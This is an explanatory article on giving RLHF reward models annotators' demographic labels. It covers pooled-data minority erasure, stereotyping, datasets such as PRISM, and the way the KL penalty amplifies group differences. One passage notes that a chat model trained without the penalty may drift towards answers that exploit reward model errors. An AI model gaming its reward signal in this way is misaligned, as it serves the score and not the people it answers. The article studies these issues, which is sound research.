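# Reward models conditioned on annotator demographics, and the risk of stereotyped preferences

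## Pooled preference data and the idea of conditioning on identity

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to turn a language model, which on its own only continues text, into a chat model whose answers people like. Developers pay annotators to compare answers. A second model, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to score any answer by how much people would like it, and developers use its scores to train the chat model.

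Developers normally pool all the comparisons and leave out who made each one. Because preferences differ and some groups supply far fewer annotators than others, a small group's preferences can have almost no effect on the reward model's scores. One proposed remedy is demographic conditioning, in which the reward model receives the annotator's age, gender, race, country or another group label along with each comparison, so that its scores can differ by group.

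### From comparisons to a chat model

The raw material is the preference pair: two answers to one prompt, with a record of which one an annotator preferred. The record holds the winner and nothing about the margin. To get from such records to scores, most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry formula. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the chance that an annotator prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

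which is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. Equal scores give a chance of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two points gives 88%. Only the difference matters. Scores of 100 and 50 fit an annotator's choice exactly as well as scores of 50 and 0, as Poddar, Wan and colleagues, in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, point out.

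Training has two phases. First, an algorithm adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible under the formula. Then the chat model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the chat model towards higher-scoring answers. This second phase uses the scores in place of the annotators' judgments, so any errors in the reward model's predictions of their preferences carry over to the chat model.

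Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the chat model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model, by raising the probability of each chosen answer relative to the rejected one. It still uses the Bradley-Terry formula but replaces the reward score with the change in an answer's probability since the start of training, so it has the same problem with pooled data.

### What the pool leaves out

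The formula gives each answer one score and has no variable for the annotator. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, called the missing information hidden context, which they defined as anything that affects annotators' choices but is not included in the reward model's input. The annotator's identity is one example, and the instruction the annotator was following is another. A public dataset from the AI company Anthropic mixes choices of the more helpful answer with choices of the more harmless one, and a reward model trained on the mixture alone gets no information about which standard applied to which pair.

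Their example is a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on all users' feedback teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. This helps most users slightly but greatly harms the students who need the money.

The arithmetic is easy to follow with two groups. Group M supplies 80% of the annotators, and 90% of its members prefer answer A to answer B. Group N supplies the other 20%, and only 10% of its members prefer A. In the pooled data, the share of choices for A is

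$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$$

A reward model that fits these data perfectly scores A about 1.05 points above B. The chat model learns to give A to everyone, so nine in ten members of N get the answer they like less, which is minority erasure. More data of the same kind would not help, because a larger sample would only make the estimate of 74% more precise. That figure describes neither group. The pool would also show 74% if every annotator in both groups leaned mildly towards A, so nobody can distinguish the two situations using only the pooled pairs.

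The problem also arises when neither group is a minority. Poddar and colleagues give the example of users who want detailed answers and users who want short ones. If the two groups are the same size, each kind of answer is preferred in 50% of the pooled comparisons, and the reward model learns no preference between them, although almost every user has one.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data and randomly drawn pairs, pooled training ranks three or more answers by Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each answer by its average chance of beating its rivals. The score reflects how often people prefer an answer but not how much it matters to them. The answer about Pell Grants therefore loses, because a student who finds the information tedious and a student who cannot afford college without the grant each contribute one comparison.

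Some evidence from real ratings suggests that it matters whom developers ask. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) repeatedly drew small panels from a sample of US participants, let each panel pick its favourite among 21 chat models, and measured how well the choice suited everyone else. The models picked by panels of 100 white participants suited the population as a whole at least as well as those picked by representative panels, but they suited non-white participants less well, a loss that an average over the whole population would have hidden. Because the panels chose between finished models, the experiment tests the effect of who is asked and gives only indirect evidence about what a reward model does with their replies. Even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a US participant's favourite among the answers on offer, a limit that no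 choice of panel removes.

### The remedy and the doubts about it

Labeling each pair with the annotator's group solves most of the problem in the two-group example. If the reward model receives this label, for example as a line of text, it can learn separate scores for M and N. The chat model can then give A to members of M and B to members of N, which raises the share of people who get their preferred answer from 74% to 90%.

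The example makes conditioning look more effective than it would usually be, because tastes in it split almost perfectly by group, and a label's usefulness depends on that split. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between answers to everyday prompts that leaned towards traditional or secular values, or towards security or self-expression. Preferences varied widely within every country, and the overall pattern was much the same across countries. For prompts like these, a country label would do little to help a reward model predict an individual's preferences. Other labels or more divisive prompts may allow better predictions, but weak prediction of individuals is the first concern.

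Conditioning on identity also risks stereotyping. Reward models usually start out as language models, which are trained on a great deal of text about women, Muslims or old people before they are trained on any annotator's choices. Given a demographic label, such a model may draw on that text and attribute to the group preferences that its members do not have.

Conditioning also raises a privacy problem, because it requires somebody to collect demographic labels and store them next to people's opinions. Kirk and colleagues describe the conversations in their dataset as highly personal, with views on abortion, religion and disputes at work. They replaced names with codes and forbade users of the data to identify anyone, but they warn that people could still be identified.

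### Group averages and individuals

Social scientists encountered the first of these worries long before reward models existed. In *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), the sociologist W. S. Robinson used the 1930 US census to correlate illiteracy with race and with foreign birth, both across the country's nine census regions and across individuals. The correlation between a region's share of Black residents and its share of illiterate residents was 0.946, while the correlation between being Black and being illiterate was only 0.203 across individuals. Regions with more immigrants tended to have less illiteracy (−0.619), even though immigrants were somewhat more likely to be illiterate than people born in the country (+0.118).

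Regional percentages show how many immigrants and how many illiterate people a region has, but not how many people are both, so very different patterns among individuals can produce the same regional totals. Robinson concluded that correlations between groups cannot substitute for correlations between individuals, and in 1958 the sociologist Hanan Selvin named this mistake the ecological fallacy.

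In work on annotators, "ecological fallacy" usually means, more broadly, inferring what a person is like from the average of their group. Robinson's figures show how wrong this inference can be even when the group difference is real. In 1930, about 10% of foreign-born residents aged ten and over were illiterate, compared with 3% of the native-born, but assuming that a given immigrant was illiterate would still have been wrong about nine times in ten.

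*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to data for training language models. It notes that white annotators may on average be more likely to mark African-American English as toxic, but that this does not make it true of every white annotator. The paper does not conclude that group averages are useless, and an average can serve as a base rate, a first guess to revise once the person's own choices are known. If all one knows about somebody is that they belong to group N, then B is the right guess. The fallacy is to treat that guess as knowledge about the person, since one member in ten prefers A.

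### Flattening and false group differences

A model with access to demographic labels can go wrong about a group in two ways. Suppose women and men both rate a comment at 3 on average on a five-point scale of offensiveness, and the ratings in both groups run from 1 to 5. A model that predicts a 3 for every woman gets the average right but is wrong about most women. This is flattening, which makes members of a group seem more alike than they are. A model that predicts varied ratings for women, but with an average of 4, shows a gap between women and men that doesn't exist. This is a false group difference, a term that also covers exaggerating or reversing a real gap. Either error can produce a stereotyped preference, one that the model assigns to a person because of the label.

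*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (2024) treats misportrayal and flattening as separate harms. It found both in four language models, using studies with 3,200 participants across 16 demographic identities. It also objects that prompting a model with an identity can essentialise that identity, treating it as what determines a person's views.

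The errors a study can find depend on what it measures. Comparing averages cannot reveal flattening. The reference data in *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) can be used to check for both errors because they include every rating that a group of real annotators gave to the same text, such as all the women's ratings of one Reddit comment. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (2026) uses an LLM judge, a language model prompted to rate texts in place of a person. Among other things, the judge must state whether an annotator's group would find a post more offensive than a broad pool of people would, less offensive, or about the same. The prompt stresses that "about the same" is the expected answer whenever the group reads the post as everyone else does. This is a sensible guard against invented differences, but an answer that gives only the direction of a difference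 cannot show whether the judge assumes that everyone in the group agrees.

### Two datasets: PRISM and Community Alignment

Testing any of this requires preference data that record each annotator's demographic groups, and few public datasets do. Much of the research relies on PRISM, which Kirk and colleagues assembled, and Community Alignment, which Zhang and colleagues (mostly at Meta) released with their survey.

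| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500, of whom 1,396 held conversations | 3,603 |
| Countries | 75 by birth, 38 by residence | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India |
| Collection | November–December 2023 | April–May and September–October 2025 |
| Task | Score answers on a slider (1–100) | Choose the best of four answers |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Median per person | 19 | 67 |
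| Not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Prompts with ten or more annotators | None | 2,582 |
| Group labels | Age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment, marital status, English proficiency, countries of birth and residence | Country, age, gender, ethnicity, education, political orientation |

PRISM participants came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. They wrote their own prompts, some on any subject they liked, some on their values and some on controversial topics. Up to four chat models answered, and the participant rated each answer between "Terrible" and "Perfect" without seeing the numeric score. The conversation continued with the highest-rated model, which gave two answers at each later turn. Any two answers with different scores form a preference pair. Participants also described their values and how an AI model should behave in their own words,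 so researchers can compare group labels with these fuller descriptions. Two years later, 530 of them returned for *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) to judge models trained on the earlier ratings.

PRISM has two weaknesses for work on group labels. First, many groups are tiny. 65% of participants are White, while 31 people are Muslim, 14 are Middle Eastern or Arab, and five are Hindu. A reward model trained on PRISM would therefore learn what "Muslim" implies from at most 31 people. Second, participants wrote their own prompts, so groups differ in what they talked about as well as in what they liked. For example, women and non-binary participants raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men, so a difference in scores between these groups may come from the topic.

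Community Alignment avoids the second difficulty by giving the same prompts and answers to many annotators. It also addresses the less obvious problem that annotators can't reveal a preference for an outlook that none of the answers expresses, whatever labels accompany their choices. When Zhang and colleagues drew four answers independently from a chat model, on average only 15% of the sets contained one that leaned towards traditional values. When they asked a model to write four answers together with diverse values, the figure rose to 60%, and they built the dataset mostly from such answers.

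The dataset's "ethnicity" label means immigrant or non-immigrant in France, Italian or foreign national in Italy, and mainly Indo-Aryan or Dravidian in India, so it does not measure the same thing across the five countries. Men make up 69% of the Indian annotators. Zhang and colleagues therefore identified a subset of 2,215 people who roughly match target shares for age, gender and ethnicity in each country. They could not also match education, partly because every annotator had to know some English.

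## How a reward model can be given annotator identity

A pooled reward model computes a score r(x, y) from a prompt x and an answer y. Demographic conditioning adds a third input, a group label g, so the score becomes r(x, y, g). The label may be a single attribute, such as an age band, or a whole profile.

### The loss with and without a label

Write y_w for the answer an annotator preferred and y_l for the other one. Training a pooled reward model means looking for the scores that minimise

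$$L_{\text{pooled}} = -\sum \log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry formula and the sum runs over all preference pairs. A pair adds little to the loss if the model gave the annotator's actual choice a high probability. The conditioned loss differs only in the label:

$$L_{\text{cond}} = -\sum \log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w, g) - r(x, y_l, g)\big)$$

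In the earlier example with groups M and N, the best pooled model puts answer A 1.05 points ahead for everyone. Its average loss per pair is 0.57, compared with 0.69 for random guessing. With group labels, the best model puts A 2.20 points ahead for M and 2.20 points behind for N, and the average loss falls to 0.33.

The same person compares both answers in a pair, so both scores are computed with the same label, and anything the label adds equally to both cancels out. If a model gave every answer three extra points whenever the annotator was a woman, the loss would not change. The label affects the loss only when it changes the difference between the two scores.

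The same holds when the chat model learns from the scores, provided the algorithm compares only answers to the same prompt. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) reports a reward model that scored identical answers about 0.24 points higher when the prompt carried a white or male attribute. This constant shift has no effect under GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that makes only such comparisons. The reward model also preferred answers tailored to the demographic attribute in the prompt. That preference does not cancel out, so GRPO would teach the chat model to tailor its answers.

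Raw scores also can't be compared across groups. A score of 5 for women and 3 for men does not mean that women like the answer more. Poddar and colleagues found that the scales of individual users' scores differed so much that they disrupted reinforcement learning. They replaced each score with the answer's average probability of beating other answers, which always lies between 0 and 1.

The chat model also needs the label to adapt its answers to the user's group, however well the reward model distinguishes the groups. Developers can include the label in the chat model's input during both training and use. Alternatively, they can generate several answers and show the user the one the reward model scores highest for the user's group.

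### A profile in the prompt

The simplest way to supply a label is to write it out in words. Kirk and colleagues reproduce the record of a real PRISM participant in *PRISM-X*, which begins:

`age: 55-64 years old; gender: Male; education: Vocational; employment: Retired; marital: Never been married;`

The last entry gives his English proficiency (native speaker). *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (Dong, Hu and Collier, 2024) puts profiles like this into the prompt of an LLM judge, followed by the user's question and two answers. The judge has to pick the answer this user would probably prefer and rate its certainty from 1 to 100. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) later reused the method on PRISM with eight attributes: age, gender, employment status, education, marital status, country of birth, country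 of residence and religion.

Suppose the retired man asked whether his town should close its centre to cars. Answer A sets out the likely effects in four neutral sentences, while answer B argues at length for closing it. He prefers A. This would fit his real choices, since he favours concise, factual answers and tends to reject wordy or opinionated ones, according to a summary that a language model wrote from his PRISM conversations. The judge receives none of this history. It has to predict his preference from "retired", "vocational" and "55-64", using only what its training texts associated with such words. The method therefore needs no preference pairs, but a stereotype can easily decide the prediction.

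Developers who do have labelled pairs can train on them by putting the profile before the prompt and minimising the conditioned loss. The man's choice then trains the reward model to score A above B whenever this profile precedes this question. This also affects its scores for profiles that share some of the same words, such as those of other retired people. Training can correct the language model's initial associations, but only for groups and topics that the data cover.

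The profile is often irrelevant to the question. Dong and colleagues call this persona sparsity, giving the example that knowing someone is a doctor reveals little about which drinks they like. They ask for a certainty rating so that developers can discard judgments where the profile was uninformative.

### A learned vector or layer for each group

A reward model can instead store each group as a vector, a list of numbers that it learns in training. In a simple version, the language model turns the prompt and answer into a list of features h(x, y), and the score is

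$$r(x, y, g) = (w + e_g) \cdot h(x, y)$$

Here w holds the weights that everyone shares, and e_g holds group g's differences from them. The vector e_g has to multiply the features, because a term that depended only on the group would cancel out of the loss.

In this design, the same pair could be scored on just two features, neutrality and length, with the man's age band as the label. Answer A has the values (1, 0) and answer B has (0, 1). If the shared weights are currently 0.5 and 0.3, and the vector for ages 55 to 64 is still all zeros, A scores 0.5 and B scores 0.3, which gives A a 55% chance of winning.

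With a learning rate of 0.1, one training step on the man's choice of A adds 0.045 to the weight on neutrality and subtracts 0.045 from the weight on length, in both the shared weights w and the vector e_g for his age band. The predicted chance that A wins rises to 59% for people aged 55 to 64 and to 57% for everyone else. With more training, the preference is stored in e_g if only people in his age band keep making similar choices, and mostly in w if everybody does.

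This calculation does not use the group's name. A developer could rename the age band "group 5" and get the same scores, so the language model's associations with words like "retired" cannot affect the scores through the label. The design can still miss differences within a group, because all 197 PRISM participants aged 55 to 64 would share one vector. It also needs labelled pairs from every group, since a group with a vector of zeros just gets the shared scores.

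Larger versions replace the vector with layers of the network. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) uses separate layers, called experts, for demographic groups. It compares this design with jury learning, a 2022 method that joins vectors for the text, the annotator and the annotator's groups, then passes the result through further layers. Both methods predict how individual people rate texts. A reward model could use either structure to produce the scores in the conditioned loss.

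### A separate model for each group

Developers can also split the data by group and train one reward model on each part. The label then only determines which model is used. A large group's choices cannot influence a small group's scores, and an auditor can inspect each model separately.

The drawback is that the models share nothing, so each has to learn from its own group's data even the preferences that nearly all annotators have, such as favoring correct answers over nonsense. In PRISM, for example, the 21 non-binary people would supply only about 400 comparisons at the dataset's average rate.

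In *Group Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023) trained a reward model for each group on only 15 or 20 examples of the group's survey answers. These models predicted the group's other answers less well than language models fine-tuned separately for each group, and improved only slowly with more examples. Zhao and colleagues suspected overfitting, in which a model memorises its examples instead of learning a pattern that carries over. A country with thousands of annotators might well provide enough data for its own model. For narrow groups, however, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, also object that there is too little data, and add that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply.

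### Learning a new group from a few examples

Zhao and colleagues built Group Preference Optimization (GPO) for groups with little data. They trained one small model on many groups to infer a group's preferences from a handful of its answers. The procedure works as follows:

1. A language model converts each question and possible answer into a vector, and the group's preference for that answer is recorded next to it as a number.
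2. The algorithm picks a training group at random and splits its data, also at random, into context examples and targets.
3. GPO receives the context examples with their preference numbers and the targets without them.
4. It predicts the missing numbers, and training adjusts it to make the true ones more probable.

The training objective, which the algorithm maximises, is

$$\mathbb{E}_{g,m}\left[\sum_{i=m+1}^{n} \log p_\theta\big(y_i^g \mid x_{1:n}, y_{1:m}^g\big)\right]$$

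where n is the number of examples for group g, m is the number that serve as context, each x is a question-and-answer vector, and each y is the group's preference for it. Because the groups and the splits keep changing, memorising any one group does not help. After training, GPO can take examples from a group it has never met and predict that group's other preferences without any change to its weights.

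The GPO experiments used survey questions and measured a group's preference for each option by the share of the group that chose it. They covered 22 US demographic groups and 14 countries. GPO trained on 40%, 60% or 80% of the groups and predicted the remaining groups' answers from 15 or 20 examples per group. Its predictions matched the real answer distributions 7.1% better than the best alternative's for the US groups and 8.4% better for the countries.

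The model is not given the group's name. Developers need a label only to collect the examples, and the same method works for any related set of answers, including one person's. In a further test on individuals, GPO was given about 12 of each person's survey answers and predicted the others better than a language model prompted with the person's income, religion, age and other demographics. The comparison somewhat favours GPO, because it had been trained on other respondents' answers and the prompted model had not.

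Answering a multiple-choice survey is very different from choosing between chat answers. Ryan and colleagues later adapted GPO to preference pairs by treating each user as a group and having GPO predict which of two answers the user chose. In 2023, Zhao and colleagues found that a language model made worse predictions when its prompt included a group's example answers than when it had no information about the group. But in Ryan and colleagues' main comparison two years later, the best prompts for the largest LLM judge, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, included examples of the user's past choices.

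### Learning from choices alone

Two methods from 2024 use users' choices, instead of demographic labels, to learn how users differ. They require only a record of which pairs came from the same person.

Variational Preference Learning (VPL), from Poddar and colleagues, replaces the label g with a hidden user vector z. A network called an encoder reads several of a user's choices and produces a mean and a variance for z, so it estimates both the vector and how uncertain it is. The reward model then scores answers as r(x, y, z). If D_u stands for the choices the encoder has read, training maximises

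$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid D_u)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w, z) - r(x, y_l, z)\big)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid D_u)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The first term is the conditioned loss with its sign reversed and z in place of g. It is high when z, inferred from some of a user's choices, predicts another of their choices. The second term measures how much the encoder's estimate q differs from a fixed starting distribution p, which discourages the encoder from overfitting z to a few choices. For a new user, the system collects a few comparisons and infers z from them. It can select the comparisons that would most reduce its uncertainty about z.

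PAL, short for pluralistic alignment, assumes that people's preferences are mixtures of a few types. Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, represent each type, or prototype, as a point in a space of possible answers. User i has an ideal point

$$a^{(i)} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k^{(i)} p_k$$

where p_1 to p_K are the prototypes and the weights w are the user's shares in them, which cannot be negative and add up to 1. The model predicts that the user will prefer whichever answer lies closer to this point. If one prototype stood for brief answers and another for detailed ones, somebody with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 would lean towards brevity. Training learns the prototypes, everyone's weights and the mapping of answers into the space all at once. To add a new user, PAL keeps the rest fixed and learns only that person's K weights. Until the person has made any choices, it uses the average of the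 users it already knows.

Researchers have also applied the idea of shared types to chat model training. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk and colleagues built each participant's vector as a weighted mixture of ten shared components, learned from the participant's PRISM ratings. They placed the vector before the prompt, where it took up the equivalent of ten tokens (the word fragments that language models process), compared with an average of 175 for a written demographic profile.

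A demographic label can be used before an annotator has compared any answers, whereas VPL and PAL need a sample of the annotator's choices, usually 5 to 15 pairs according to Ryan and colleagues. But the label is the same for everyone in the group, while a vector learned from choices can distinguish two retired men of the same age. Learned types need not match demographic groups. When Ryan and colleagues had a language model describe each PRISM user's tastes from past choices, the descriptions did not visibly cluster by demographic group.

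Neither method works if a dataset doesn't record which choices came from the same person. Halpern and colleagues note that infinitely many mixtures of individual preferences could then produce the same data. They train a set of reward models so that, for each pair of responses, the share of models that score a response higher matches the share of annotators who chose it. This preserves the disagreement but cannot show which response a particular user would prefer.

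### Combined, missing and rare labels

Using several attributes at once makes a profile more specific but multiplies the groups. Six age bands, three genders and five ethnicities make 90 combinations. PRISM has 21 non-binary participants, so dividing them by age band alone would leave an average of fewer than four per band. A developer can instead learn one vector for each age band, gender and ethnicity and add the three that apply to an annotator, which takes 14 vectors instead of 90. This assumes that age shifts preferences in the same way for women and men. Without extra terms for combinations, the model cannot represent a preference specific to older women.

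Written profiles avoid this problem because a prompt can list any number of attributes. Dong and colleagues tested how the number of attributes affects GPT-4's stated certainty. On about 3,000 survey predictions, GPT-4's certainty exceeded the threshold of 80 for 480 predictions with the full profile, 239 with only education, location and ethnicity, and 10 with only religion. Four of those ten were correct. A model should be less certain when it knows less about a person, but on about 990 PRISM comparisons, the number above the threshold fell only from 120 with the full profile to 92 with religion alone. Dong and colleagues attribute the small drop to large differences in answer quality, which made the better answer obvious regardless of who was judging.

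When a group has few annotators, developers can merge it with other groups, though this may average away the differences they wanted to keep. They can also penalise large values in e_g, which keeps the group's scores close to the shared ones unless its data strongly support a difference. A language model given a written profile will produce a judgment for any group, even one with no annotators. When there are fewer annotators, that judgment depends more on the model's prior associations, and there is less data to check it against.

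Some people will decline to give a demographic label. The *PRISM-X* training method counts every preference pair twice with equal weight, once with the annotator's own vector and once with a generic vector that everyone shares. A user without their own vector gets the generic one. A model with group labels could be trained the same way, so that it falls back on pooled preferences when a label is missing. This is better than treating "unknown" as one more group, which would teach the model only about those who declined, who may be unusual.

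### Where the label comes from in use

Annotators usually report their demographics in a survey, but a deployed system has to obtain g for each user. One alternative is to use demographic labels only in training. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) keeps the ordinary score r(x, y) and adds a constraint that the reward model should predict choices equally well across groups. Users then don't have to reveal their demographics, but each answer still gets the same score for everyone, so in the example with M and N, one group would still get the answer that most of its members like less.

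If the system needs a label, the user can state it, for instance on a settings page. This is closest to how annotators supplied their own labels, and the user can correct the label or leave it blank. Dong and colleagues argue that personalisation should be opt-in, with no disadvantage for people who refuse. A company can also take the label from an account that holds the user's date of birth or country. That saves the user effort, but the entry may be out of date, and the user may have supplied it for another purpose.

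The remaining option is to infer the label from behaviour. *Conf-Profile* (2025) uses a language model to do this from a person's searches and the topics of videos they watched. For one user, whose topics included student life, cars and video games, the model predicted a man aged 18 to 23, which matched his own report. It also guessed from searches about a 100-day anniversary that he was in a relationship. Inferred labels add a second source of error, because the reward model was trained on labels people reported themselves and now receives guesses. They can also make the reasoning circular. If a system labels somebody a man because of his hobbies and then predicts his tastes from that label, it will predict men's tastes for a woman with the same hobbies.

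Participants in *PRISM-X* rated how acceptable they found different methods of personalisation on a scale from 0 to 100. On average, they gave 74 to methods that rely on preferences they state or ratings they give, and 53 to methods that infer their preferences from demographics, chat history or psychological traits.

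## What group labels can and cannot recover in principle

How much a group label can help depends on how far people's disagreements lie between groups and how far they lie within them.

### Disagreement between and within groups

Let Y be 1 if an annotator prefers the more formal of two answers and 0 if they prefer the informal one, and let G be the annotator's group. The law of total variance splits the variation in Y into two parts:

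$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}\big(E[Y \mid G]\big) + E\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid G)\big]$$

The first term on the right is the variation between group averages, and the second is the average variation within groups. A model that has only the label can at best predict each group's average, so the second term stays unexplained however much data the developer collects.

Suppose two groups, P and Q, are the same size, and 60% of P and 40% of Q prefer the formal answer. Half of all people then prefer it, so the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each group's average is 0.1 from the overall average, so the variance between groups is 0.1² = 0.01. The remaining 0.24 is within the groups, so the group label explains 4% of the variance (0.01 / 0.25).

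The label is still useful. It lets a model guess "formal" for P and "informal" for Q and be right 60% of the time, whereas any guess made without it is right half the time. The average Bradley-Terry loss falls only from 0.693 to 0.673, so a developer who looked at the loss alone might discard a label that would let the model guess correctly for one more person in ten.

A label can also explain more variance but be less useful. If 90% of P and 70% of Q preferred the formal answer, the label would explain about 6% of the variance. But the best guess would be "formal" for everybody, so accuracy would be 80% with or without the label. The label changes the best guess only when the majorities of the two groups favour different answers.

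The variation within groups also has two possible causes. Perhaps 60% of P's members always choose the formal answer, or perhaps every member chooses it 60% of the time. If each annotator judges only one pair, the data look the same. But in the first case a person's past choices would predict the next one perfectly, while in the second no method could predict it with more than 60% accuracy. Telling the two cases apart requires repeated choices by the same people. *Who and What?* (2026), a study of hatefulness and offensiveness ratings, similarly gives each annotator a personal baseline in its statistical model, because one annotator may be far more sensitive to hateful posts than another.

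### How training widens a group difference

Even a modest difference between groups can become very large once a chat model trains on the reward model's scores. The usual objective for this training is

$$\max_{\pi}\; E_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x, y, g)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here π is the chat model being trained, and π_ref, the reference model, is a copy of it from before this training began. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the chat model's answer probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains that without this penalty, the chat model may drift towards answers that exploit the reward model's errors.

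The best solution multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by e^{r/β} and rescales the results to add up to 1. With two answers, A and B, this means

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} \times e^{(r(A) - r(B))/\beta}$$

If 60% of group P and 40% of group Q prefer the formal answer, a reward model that fits both groups perfectly scores that answer ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405 higher than the other for P and 0.405 lower for Q. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write either answer and the KL penalty coefficient β is 0.1. Dividing the gap by β gives log-odds of 4.05, or odds of about 58 to 1. The trained chat model then gives P the formal answer 98.3% of the time and Q 1.7% of the time. A 20-point difference in the groups' preferences becomes a difference of almost 97 points in how often they receive the formal answer.

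In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) proved the general result that RLHF and DPO both raise the human shares to the power of 1/β. They report that developers typically choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1, which makes the exponent between 10 and 100.

The table shows what happens to members of P and Q at different strengths, including the 40% of each group who disagree with their group's majority.

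| Training | P gets the formal answer | Q gets the formal answer | How often people get the answer they prefer | How often people who disagree with their group's majority do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, any β | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| With label, β = 1 | 60% | 40% | 52% | 40% |
| With label, β = 0.1 | 98.3% | 1.7% | 59.7% | 1.7% |
| With label, β = 0.01 | Over 99.9% | Under 0.1% | 60% | Under 0.1% |

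At a β of 0.1, conditioning gets close to 60%, the best result the label allows. But people who disagree with their group's majority almost never get the answer they like, whereas pooled training gave it to them half the time, so in this example conditioning creates minority erasure inside each group. The reward model's scores still imply a split of 60 to 40, so the erasure happens in the next phase of training, after which the chat model treats nearly every member of P as someone who likes formal answers.

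A β of 1 preserves the human shares, but the chat model then picks the formal answer for a random 60% of its replies to P, regardless of who is asking. So people get their preferred answer only 52% of the time.

These figures depend on four assumptions: there are only two possible answers, the reward model reproduces the human shares exactly, training reaches the best solution, and the reference model gives both answers equal probability. The last is the least realistic. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) generated pairs of answers with Llama-2-7B and found that the reference model very often gave one of the two nearly all the probability. They suspect this is partly because the answers differ in length, since each additional word makes an answer less probable.

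A high β can hide group differences by keeping the output close to the reference model's. If the reference model wrote the formal answer 99 times for every informal one, a β of 1 would give P the formal answer 99.3% of the time and Q 98.5% of the time, so the label would hardly matter. A low β exaggerates group differences, but at 0.1 Q would still get the formal answer 63% of the time, although most of its members prefer the informal one.

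*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) showed that, at the low regularization strengths in common use, the objective itself tends to favour a single kind of answer, so a better training algorithm would not solve this problem. Slocum and colleagues therefore changed the objective by separating the reward for variety from the penalty for diverging from the reference model. With the right setting, their method reproduces the human shares, weighted by the reference model's probabilities.

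In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, however, the method worked best at settings that still favoured the majority somewhat, possibly because a bias towards the majority helps to filter out random error. Annotators disagreed on 37% of pairs in the dataset, and much of this disagreement may have been such error. So whether it is a mistake to give P the formal answer 98% of the time depends on why 40% of its annotators chose the other one, and it does little harm if they chose carelessly.

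### Combining the label with a person's own choices

A system that has seen some of a person's choices does not have to rely on the group average. Partial pooling blends the two. In the notation of Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, which applies the method to reward models, the estimate for person j is

$$\hat{\theta}_j = \omega_j\, \hat{\theta}_j^{\text{own}} + (1 - \omega_j)\, \hat{\theta}_{\text{pool}}, \qquad \omega_j = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V_j}$$

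The first estimate on the right comes from the person's own data alone, and the second is the average over other people. τ² is the variance of people's true preferences around that average, and V_j is the sampling variance of the person's own estimate, which shrinks as they make more choices. For someone who has made no choices, the estimate is the average. The weight on a person's own data grows as they make more choices, and grows faster if people differ a lot.

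The Beta distribution makes this easy to calculate when estimating how often a person chooses the formal answer. A new member of P could start from Beta(6, 4), which has a mean of 0.6 and works like a record of ten earlier choices, six formal and four informal. If this person then chooses the formal answer in 2 of 10 comparisons, adding the counts gives Beta(8, 12), and the estimate falls from 0.6 to 0.4. This is halfway between the group's rate and the person's own rate of 0.2, because τ² and V_j are both about 0.022 here, so ω is one half.

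For a member of Q, the estimate would start from Beta(4, 6) and end at 0.3 after the same ten choices. The two people's estimates were 20 points apart before any choices because of their labels. The gap is 10 points after ten identical choices and would be 2 after 90, so the label matters most when the system knows nothing else about a person.

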